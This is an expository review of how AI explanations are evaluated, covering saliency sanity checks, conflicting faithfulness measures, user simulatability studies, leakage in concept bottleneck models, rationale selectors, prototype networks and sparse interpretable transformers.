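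The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled several layers of the network, so someone who only looked at the pictures would have missed how much the map had changed. The map also shows whether each pixel counts for or against the label, and when they took that into account, its correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

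Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but for an image of a handwritten zero, they still marked most of the digit as evidence. They note that if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses of CT scans, it explains nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

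Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that drew random dots would pass, because its maps would differ every time. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) therefore treat sensitivity to the model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

Whether a method fails the test may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop highlights that object and passes the test, because its maps differ from those of a random network. When a picture shows only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it, so similarity between maps is harder to interpret.

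### Planting the right answer

Another advantage of the pictures with two objects is that researchers know what a correct map should show, which they normally don't. As *XAI-Units* (2025) explains, without known correct attributions, most measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors. They can show that LIME did better than the gradient, for example, but both may be poor.

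Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to get a known answer against which to check an explanation. Researchers can apply the explanation method to a model they can already read. If the bank's scorecard does not use an applicant's postcode, LIME's explanation of the scorecard should give the postcode no weight. Researchers can also invent data according to a rule, train a black box on them and see whether the explanation recovers the rule. Nauta and colleagues stress that researchers who do this need to check that the model has learned the rule, for example by confirming that its accuracy is almost perfect.

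A model can be highly accurate without using every invented feature. If two of the features contain the same information, the model may use either one, and an explanation that names only one could be right. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data have a similar problem, because a feature with no information about the outcome can still be useful to the model.

The correct value for a feature can also be unclear, because the gradient and SHAP can give different values without either being wrong. The clearest tests therefore use features that the model certainly ignores. These tests can expose a bad method, but a method that passes on a simple scorecard model may still fail on a network with millions of parameters.

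### Do the tests agree with each other?

Several studies from 2026 compare the computed measures and find that the measures agree only in part. *DocXEval* (2026) tests explanations of models that read documents. One of its faithfulness measures ranked the explanation methods somewhat like other measures did, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two of the measures had no correlation with the rest.

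*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a test that builds a small predictor from the explanations and checks how well it reproduces the black box's predictions on unseen cases. Across 1,040 combinations of data set, model and data split, the test's ranking of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.452 with the ranking from an established measure based on replacing features. Very roughly, the two tests agree on which of two methods is better two times out of three, compared with half the time by chance.

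Some of this disagreement comes from arbitrary settings, such as what replaces a deleted feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work in which the measures depended heavily on undocumented settings. The paper recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

But the measures can also give conflicting results because they test different claims. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has both high debts and a low income, and anyone who has both missed payments and a short credit history. An applicant with all four problems is refused. One explanation lists her high debts and low income, and another lists her high debts and missed payments.

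| Explanation | If she had only these problems | If she had only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| High debts and low income | Refused | Refused |
| High debts and missed payments | Accepted | Accepted |

The explanation that names debts and income is perfectly sufficient, because those two problems alone would lead to a refusal. But it has no comprehensiveness, because removing them changes nothing. The explanation that names debts and missed payments is perfectly comprehensive, because removing those two problems would change the decision, but it is not at all sufficient, because they would not lead to a refusal on their own. The two measures therefore rank the explanations in opposite orders, even though neither measure is wrong.

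*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity compares the output changes that an attribution predicts with those that actually happen. The paper argues that requiring faithfulness does not specify what an explanation should describe about the model, so anyone choosing a measure has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

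In this example, debts and income would be the more useful reasons for an auditor checking whether the refusal followed the bank's rules, since that pair alone justifies the refusal. The applicant would learn more from debts and missed payments, because fixing both would get her the loan. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement* examines one bank's proposed procedure for choosing these reasons, and finds that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind the procedure but leaves others unresolved.

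### Can people predict the model?

Unlike these tests, simulatability tests involve people reading explanations. They measure how well someone who has seen explanations can predict what the model will do on other inputs. The two main kinds are forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, and then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

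Tests that ask people to predict a model's output from an explanation are easy to get wrong. LIME's explanations usually display the probability that the model predicted, so a participant who sees one can report the model's prediction without understanding the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They showed participants explanations of some cases and tested them on others. They compared each person's predictions before and after seeing the explanations, since people can learn a lot about a model just from examples of its outputs. The model was right on half of the test cases, so participants could not do well by simply giving the true answer. Participants had to predict every case, because otherwise a method that explains only the easy ones would have an advantage.

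In the forward test, each person studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. Any improvement should come from the explanations, though practice could also contribute.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One kind was LIME, another was a "prototype" method that shows the most similar known case, and a third combined several methods. The students gave 2,166 usable responses about two neural networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

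Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points for incomes, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, but by only 1.0 for reviews. No other method clearly helped with either kind of data when results from the two kinds of test were combined. When results from the two kinds of data were combined, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. The composite changed accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points, so giving people more explanations did not reliably help.

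One of their failures shows why. The model classified as positive a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Replacing only "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" changed its judgement to negative. LIME had given these words tiny weights, so nobody could have guessed from its explanation that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 responses from people who had seen explanations of various kinds were correct.

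Even the positive results are uncertain. If LIME made no difference, a change as large as the one for incomes would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. But Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, one for each method and kind of data, and the probability of at least one result this unlikely occurring by chance is roughly 13%. The margins of error are also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

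Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. For reviews, each extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest relationship is still possible, but researchers can't assume that people know which explanations have helped them.

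Simulatability doesn't prove faithfulness either, because someone could predict a model's outputs fairly well from a false explanation, as with Rudin's imitation model based on race. Counterfactual tests can reveal this if researchers change one of two correlated factors while keeping the other fixed.

### What researchers do in practice

Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12:

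| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation faithful to the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why this output and not another? |
| Covariate complexity | Are its features, and how they combine, easy to understand? |
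| Compactness | Is it short? |
| Composition | Is it well presented? |
| Confidence | Does it come with an accurate measure of certainty? |
| Context | Is it relevant to the user's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? |
| Controllability | Can the user interact with it or correct it? |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility. Some properties conflict. For example, a complete explanation of a large network could not be compact.

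Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with anecdotal evidence, meaning examples the researchers had picked, which may show the method at its best. Another 58% measured at least one of the twelve properties, but 73 of those papers measured only one, often coherence, which is whether explanations match what people expect.

Only 22% of the papers included a user study, and 23% of those studies (about 5% of all the papers) involved experts in the relevant field. The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

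Some researchers have principled reasons for leaving users out of evaluations. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the network more accurately. This is a good reason not to measure faithfulness by asking people for their opinion, but it doesn't justify claiming, without checking, that people can understand a method.

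A later count produced a much lower figure. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

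This figure is almost certainly too low. A paper that described its experiment only in the main text would not have been among the 253. The search also looked for words like "user" next to "test", "trial" or "evaluation" but not next to "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The 18,254 papers may also include many that apply an existing method or discuss explainability in general. Suh and colleagues accept that their search is imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%.

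Nauta and colleagues read the papers, so their 22% is a better estimate for new methods at leading conferences. It may not hold for the rest of the field or for papers published since 2020.

Some of these tests are also poorly designed or reported. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some used only two or three experts. Others simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. Since Hase and Bansal found no clear link between ratings and successful predictions, such approval is weak evidence that participants understood the model.

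## What does it cost to build explanations into a neural network?

An EBM needs inputs that mean something to a person, and pixels do not. Researchers have therefore built neural networks that first turn a photograph or a text into a form that people can understand, then predict only from that. Because the explanation is a step in the network's calculation, in principle nobody has to test whether a separate method has described that calculation correctly. Such networks often lose some accuracy. They can regain it by passing information through the readable step in a way that people don't notice, but this makes the explanation false.

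### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, before predicting an image's label. The early layers turn an image x into concept scores g(x) at a layer called the concept bottleneck, which has one unit for each concept. The last layers compute the output f(g(x)) from those scores alone.

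To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to match the number of concepts and add a second loss. One loss, L_Y, compares the output with the true label y. The other, L_C, compares each concept score with the value cⱼ that a person recorded for that concept. Training lowers a weighted sum of the two:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

In joint training, both halves of the network learn together, and λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If λ is zero, training ignores the concepts and produces an ordinary network. A larger λ ties the network's scores more closely to the concepts. In sequential training, the early layers learn the concepts first, and the last layers then learn to predict the label from the early layers' scores. In independent training, the last layers learn from people's concept labels instead of the network's scores.

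Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (the CUB dataset), with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The error for the X-rays is the root mean squared error, in grades.

| Network | Birds: species wrong | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 0.441 |
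| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

For birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. For knees, it did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential network needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary one. This is probably because radiologists use these ten concepts to decide the grade, so the scores can capture most of what determines it. No such rule links the 112 attributes to a bird's species.

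The bottleneck can also protect against misleading patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto their own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. The test was artificial, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to help this way.

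### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and rerun the last layers. Suppose, to simplify, that the last step for knees is a weighted sum:

grade = 0.3 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

The network scores joint narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2, so the grade is 1.9. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the bone spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.9.

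Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded concept labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so the experiment does not show how often they would notice a wrong score or correct it properly.

Correcting a network's concept scores works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint network on knee X-rays with a low λ of 0.01, replacing its scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The independent network improved most when every concept was corrected, because its last layers had learned from true values. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the other bottleneck networks.

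### The cost of labelling

Someone has to label the concepts in the training images. The original bird collection has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. The ten knee concepts required about 364,000 labels, which came from radiologists. Users do not have to label new images, because the trained network predicts the concepts.

The bird labels were poor despite the 3.7 million entries, because only one crowd worker looked at each photograph. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even those where the wings are hidden. They also dropped attributes that applied to too few species, which left 112.

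Language models that accept images have made labelling much cheaper. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, paid about $0.16 per concept for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name the concept and label around 1,000 images. At that rate, their 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost about $424. They estimate that the alternative of running an object detector on every ImageNet photograph for every concept would take about 300 days on one graphics processor. Automatic labelling also works for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a program that labelled over a trillion pieces of text for a language model with a concept layer. But the labels may be wrong, and De Santis and colleagues had no human labels to check theirs against.

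### Leakage

Suppose a network must distinguish two equally common species using only one concept, "curved beak", and both species have curved beaks. If the concept score could only be yes or no, the last layer would have to guess. But the score is usually a number between 0 and 1. If training gives one species scores near 0.91 and the other scores near 0.97, a cut-off at 0.94 separates them perfectly. A user sees a high score for "curved beak" in both cases and cannot tell that the second decimal place decided the species.

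This is leakage: the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts express. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label y for someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, knowing that the beak is curved leaves one bit of uncertainty (a choice between two equally likely species), and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that even concepts with no information about the label can give high accuracy through leakage, because their scores preserve some of the structure of the original data.

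Rounding the scores to yes or no would stop this trick, but some others would still work. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained on the majority-vote labels can recognise the species and then fill in all 112 concepts as if from a lookup table. It would match every label without using the beak. The majority-vote labels agree with crowd workers' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The joint network of Koh and colleagues agreed with the majority-vote labels 96.9% of the time, so it probably inferred many concepts from the species. However, careless crowd workers must account for some of the roughly 18% disagreement.

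To estimate how well the concepts predict species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' labels alone, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas bottleneck networks with the same 112 concepts often exceed 70%. The concepts are therefore unlikely to account for all of the networks' accuracy, although 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of a colour or shape that a yes-or-no label loses.

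They then looked for the source of the rest. They trained networks to predict only the concepts, froze the networks, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept scores. When each score could use the whole photograph, the classifier was right 72% of the time. When each score could use only a 33-by-33-pixel patch, the classifier's accuracy fell to 43%, although the network still predicted 90.4% of the concepts correctly, compared with 95.8% before. Much of the information about species in the "beak" and "wing" scores therefore came from elsewhere in the picture.

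Adding the species loss to the patch-based network raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This shows how leakage recovers accuracy, since the predictions improved as the scores moved away from the concepts they were named after.

Using small patches does not guarantee that a concept's score comes from the body part it names, either. With the majority-vote labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. A birdwatcher who looks at a tail and corrects its score may therefore be changing a number that the last layer uses as evidence about the head. Training on the labels for individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head considerably.

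These results cast doubt on sequential training, a common safeguard against leakage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because the species loss never affects the concept scores, and reports 72.1% accuracy on birds with only 16 concepts. But Saralajew and colleagues also kept the species loss from affecting the scores when they got 72% from whole photographs. If every crow has the same concept labels, a network trained only on those labels can still learn to recognise crows.

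When the list of concepts is incomplete, some leakage may be necessary for good predictions, and Saralajew and colleagues do not want to remove all of it. They want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. That seems right, especially when someone such as a radiologist relies on the model's stated reason.

### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, claim to go "beyond the current accuracy-vs-interpretability trade-off", with accuracy as good as an ordinary network's or better. They give each concept two lists of numbers, called embeddings: c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. The network estimates the probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two lists:

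c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The last layer receives the mixed lists, and the user sees the probabilities. To correct a concept, the user sets its probability p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists instead of mixing them. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the network learns to respond to them.

The network computes the lists from the image, so two birds with identical probabilities can have different lists. If each list has 16 numbers, the last layer receives 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts, and the user sees only a summary of them.

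Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the last layer uses this extra information. A concept embedding model trained on the labels for individual photographs identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier given only the visible probabilities identified 52.2%, while one given the hidden lists identified 68.6%. About 15 percentage points of the model's accuracy therefore seem to depend on information that its explanation leaves out. With the majority-vote labels, the gap was 7 points.

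They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's probability, which is part of the model's explanation, fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. This is strong evidence that concept embeddings don't escape the trade-off, at least on birds, because they regain accuracy partly by making the explanation less faithful.

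A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. In one training run each, the excess was 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

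### Concepts written by a language model

Most image collections have no concept labels. Label-free CBM and LaBo, two methods from 2023, use a language model to describe what each class looks like and take phrases from the descriptions as concepts. A vision-language model then scores how well each phrase fits an image, replacing the human labellers.

The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists published accuracies of 71.95% for Label-free CBM and 83.97% for LaBo. Label-free CBM is built on ResNet-50, a black-box network that gets about 76% on its own. LaBo is built on a different network, so its higher score doesn't show that its concepts are better.

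The choice of phrases may not matter. Tapli and colleagues gave a bottleneck of this kind random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes". It still correctly classified more than 85% of images from 100 ImageNet classes.

The reason is simple algebra. In these bottlenecks, each concept score is a weighted sum of the underlying network's features, and the output is a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the black box predicts a class from 3z₁ + z₂. A bottleneck has the scores a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂. Then

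2a + b = 3z₁ + z₂

so the bottleneck reproduces the black box exactly, whatever a and b are called. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove the general case. If there are at least as many random scores as features, the last layer can on average copy any linear classifier of the features without error. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and bottlenecks for ImageNet often have more concepts than that.

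Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts the last layer can use for each class. With an average of five per class, accuracy on ImageNet was 41.5% for a layer of random scores and 60.3% for Label-free CBM. The limit also makes explanations more complete, because without it people usually see only the few largest contributions. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

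But the limit does not always prevent leakage. With five scores per species, the random layer correctly identified 68.9% of the birds, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM. The underlying network had already learned to recognise these species, so even random mixtures of its features were informative.

Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM reached 73.2% on ImageNet with five concepts per class, about three points below the black box. De Santis and colleagues found a flaw in how it labels concepts. It looks for a concept only in pictures of the classes for which the language model suggested it. If the language model suggests "orange beak" only for puffins, learning that concept is almost the same as learning to recognise puffins. When De Santis and colleagues used random words as concepts, VLG-CBM nearly matched the black box on birds with only one or two concepts per prediction. They conclude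 that it is effectively a black box itself.

### The best results so far

De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from the black box instead of using a language model to guess them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the black box's internal activity into separate patterns. GPT-4.1 names each pattern based on pictures that strongly activate it, then labels more pictures for that concept. The researchers train a new bottleneck on the named concepts and limit it so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a prediction.

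| Images | Black box | Bottleneck with about five concepts | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 points |
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 points |

These are among the most credible figures of 2026 for how much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses, because the study both limited the number of concepts and ran a test with random words. In that test, on birds, real concepts were more accurate than random words when the limit was three to five concepts, but about equally accurate when it was ten or more. De Santis and colleagues concede that random words still do far better than guessing, so some leakage remains. A bottleneck without leakage would probably lose more accuracy than the table shows.

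Tapli and colleagues report higher accuracy with a bottleneck trained to imitate a classifier that has none. They also add a simple non-linear step before the concept scores, which prevents the algebraic shortcut. On 100 ImageNet classes, replacing the real concepts with random words now lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. With real concepts, the bottleneck reached 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for a classifier using the same underlying network directly.

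With the strongest underlying network they tried, the gap nearly disappears, at 96.1% against 96.6%. On all 1,000 classes, their best bottleneck gets 81.6%. But they didn't limit the number of concepts per decision as De Santis and colleagues did, and they say researchers still need to check these bottlenecks for leakage. A drop of 25 points with random words would still leave accuracy at around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Their results show that a bottleneck can be very accurate, but they don't yet show that its accuracy comes from the concepts.

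### Selecting words before predicting

A text classifier can use some of the words in its input as its explanation, called a rationale. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) divided a classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks the words that form the rationale, and a predictor receives only those words.

Let zₜ be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. Training lowers

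(prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises long rationales, and the λ₂ term penalises scattered words, so the selector tends to keep a few short phrases. Nobody has to mark the right words in the training data. But training becomes harder because each word is either kept or dropped, which means training cannot improve the selection in small steps. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled many selections and made the successful ones more likely.

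The system was trained on beer reviews in which drinkers had rated appearance, smell and taste separately. When it predicted the rating for appearance, about 96% of the words it kept came from passages that people had marked as describing appearance.

This structure doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the predictor receives only the words the selector keeps. Such a rationale would also score perfectly on a sufficiency test. Training rewards the selector and the predictor together for accurate predictions, so the selected words can become a code for the rating. For example, the selector might detect from the whole review that the drinker disliked the beer, and then keep only the word "the". For a favourable review, it keeps only "a". The predictor learns that "the" means a low rating, so its predictions are accurate even though the explanation is worthless.

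Even a single selected word can carry such a code, because choosing one word out of 100 can convey up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, while a choice between "good" and "bad" requires only one. The code may also be hard to spot. If the selector bases its decision on the taste but keeps "lovely golden colour" whenever it predicts a high rating, the rationale looks sensible but is a post-hoc rationalisation.

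Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this failure and address it by adding a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector threw away. They penalise the selector when the third network succeeds. A selector that kept only "the" would be penalised, because the discarded words would reveal the rating. The penalty pushes the selector to keep the real evidence, but it does not explain why the selector chose those words, because the selector is still a black box.

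### Comparing images with prototypes

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), including Rudin, introduced the bird networks that she recommends. Their network, ProtoPNet, divides a photograph into a grid and computes a list of numbers for each patch. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, each taken from a patch of a training photograph. For every prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new photograph and converts the distance d between their lists into a similarity:

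similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. A user can therefore see that a patch on this bird's wing resembled a patch on a particular woodpecker's wing, and how much that added to the score for woodpeckers.

Training ProtoPNet requires species labels but no concept labels. Chen and colleagues reported that the model was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

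The similarities are part of the calculation, but they measure how close two lists of numbers are, and two patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly by altering photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice. They also showed that ordinary image compression can change the similarities considerably. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and the ratings often differed from the network's.

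The highlighted patch can be misleading too. Saralajew and colleagues note that a deep network's features may not correspond to the matching location in the image, because each feature can draw on a much larger area. ProtoPNet may highlight a wing even though the numbers it computes for that patch also depend on the head or the background.

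## Can a language model be built to be readable inside?

A network that identifies birds can use concepts such as beak shape and wing colour, but nobody can list in advance everything a language model will need to compute, because it may have to continue a contract, a recipe or a computer program. Two companies have still tried to train readable language models, and they report very different overheads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than an ordinary model of the same ability. Guide Labs, which makes the model Steerling-8B, reports only a small, fixed overhead in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI's researchers simplified the whole network, while Guide Labs made only the last step of its model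 readable.

### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal parts. They write that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected an older kind of network one neuron at a time and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets.

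Most neurons become active in patterns that match no concept a person would recognise. One suspected cause is superposition. A network that has 1,000 neurons but has to represent 5,000 concepts can use a combination of neurons for each concept. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so a person can learn very little from looking at one neuron.

### Setting most weights to zero

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. The weights determine which numbers affect which others. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so almost every number affects the others.

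Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and allowed them very few connections. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again because training still calculates an update for it at every step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

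To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. One task is to close a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string of text, because Python adds to them in different ways.

For each task, Gao and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and the individual numbers that a layer reads or writes, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. The search method, called pruning, gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value on ordinary code, so it no longer carries information about the current input. A second round of training adjusts the switches but not the weights, to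 lower both the loss on the task and the number of active nodes. This produces the smallest circuit the method can find with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Gao and colleagues count a model as more interpretable if its circuits have fewer edges on average.

### How a model closes a quotation

A Python string can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on one page with every weight shown.

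In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it shows where the string starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind it is.

A later layer uses attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information to copy. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. At the end of the string, attention therefore goes to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

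The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that a person could understand it without examples of the task.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one square bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than keeping an exact count, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

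This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the cut-off is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. Among 40 tokens they give an average of 0.05, which is below the cut-off, so the model predicts only one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. These successful predictions are better evidence for their explanation than the small size of the circuit. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models also rely on some kind of average.

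These are favourable cases, however. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even in its simplified form, the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

### Are the circuits faithful?

Freezing everything outside a circuit leaves the model able to do the task, while freezing only the circuit severely damages its performance. DeYoung and colleagues apply the same two checks, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, to highlighted words rather than to the inside of a network.

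Passing both checks doesn't prove that a circuit fully explains how the model does the task. Freezing a node at its average hides any effect that its variation might have. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other pieces of code. If the node is irrelevant, the answer should stay the same. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this test was much harder to pass, and they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

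A circuit also explains what a weight does in only one task, and the weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore studied single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero and found the places where this changed the model's predictions most. They then had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash write roughly 100 short rules that might describe those places. One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters almost only where "import" or "from" appears in the code.

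To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight and put it back only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and putting the weight back everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens. A weight counted as interpretable only if its best rule reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

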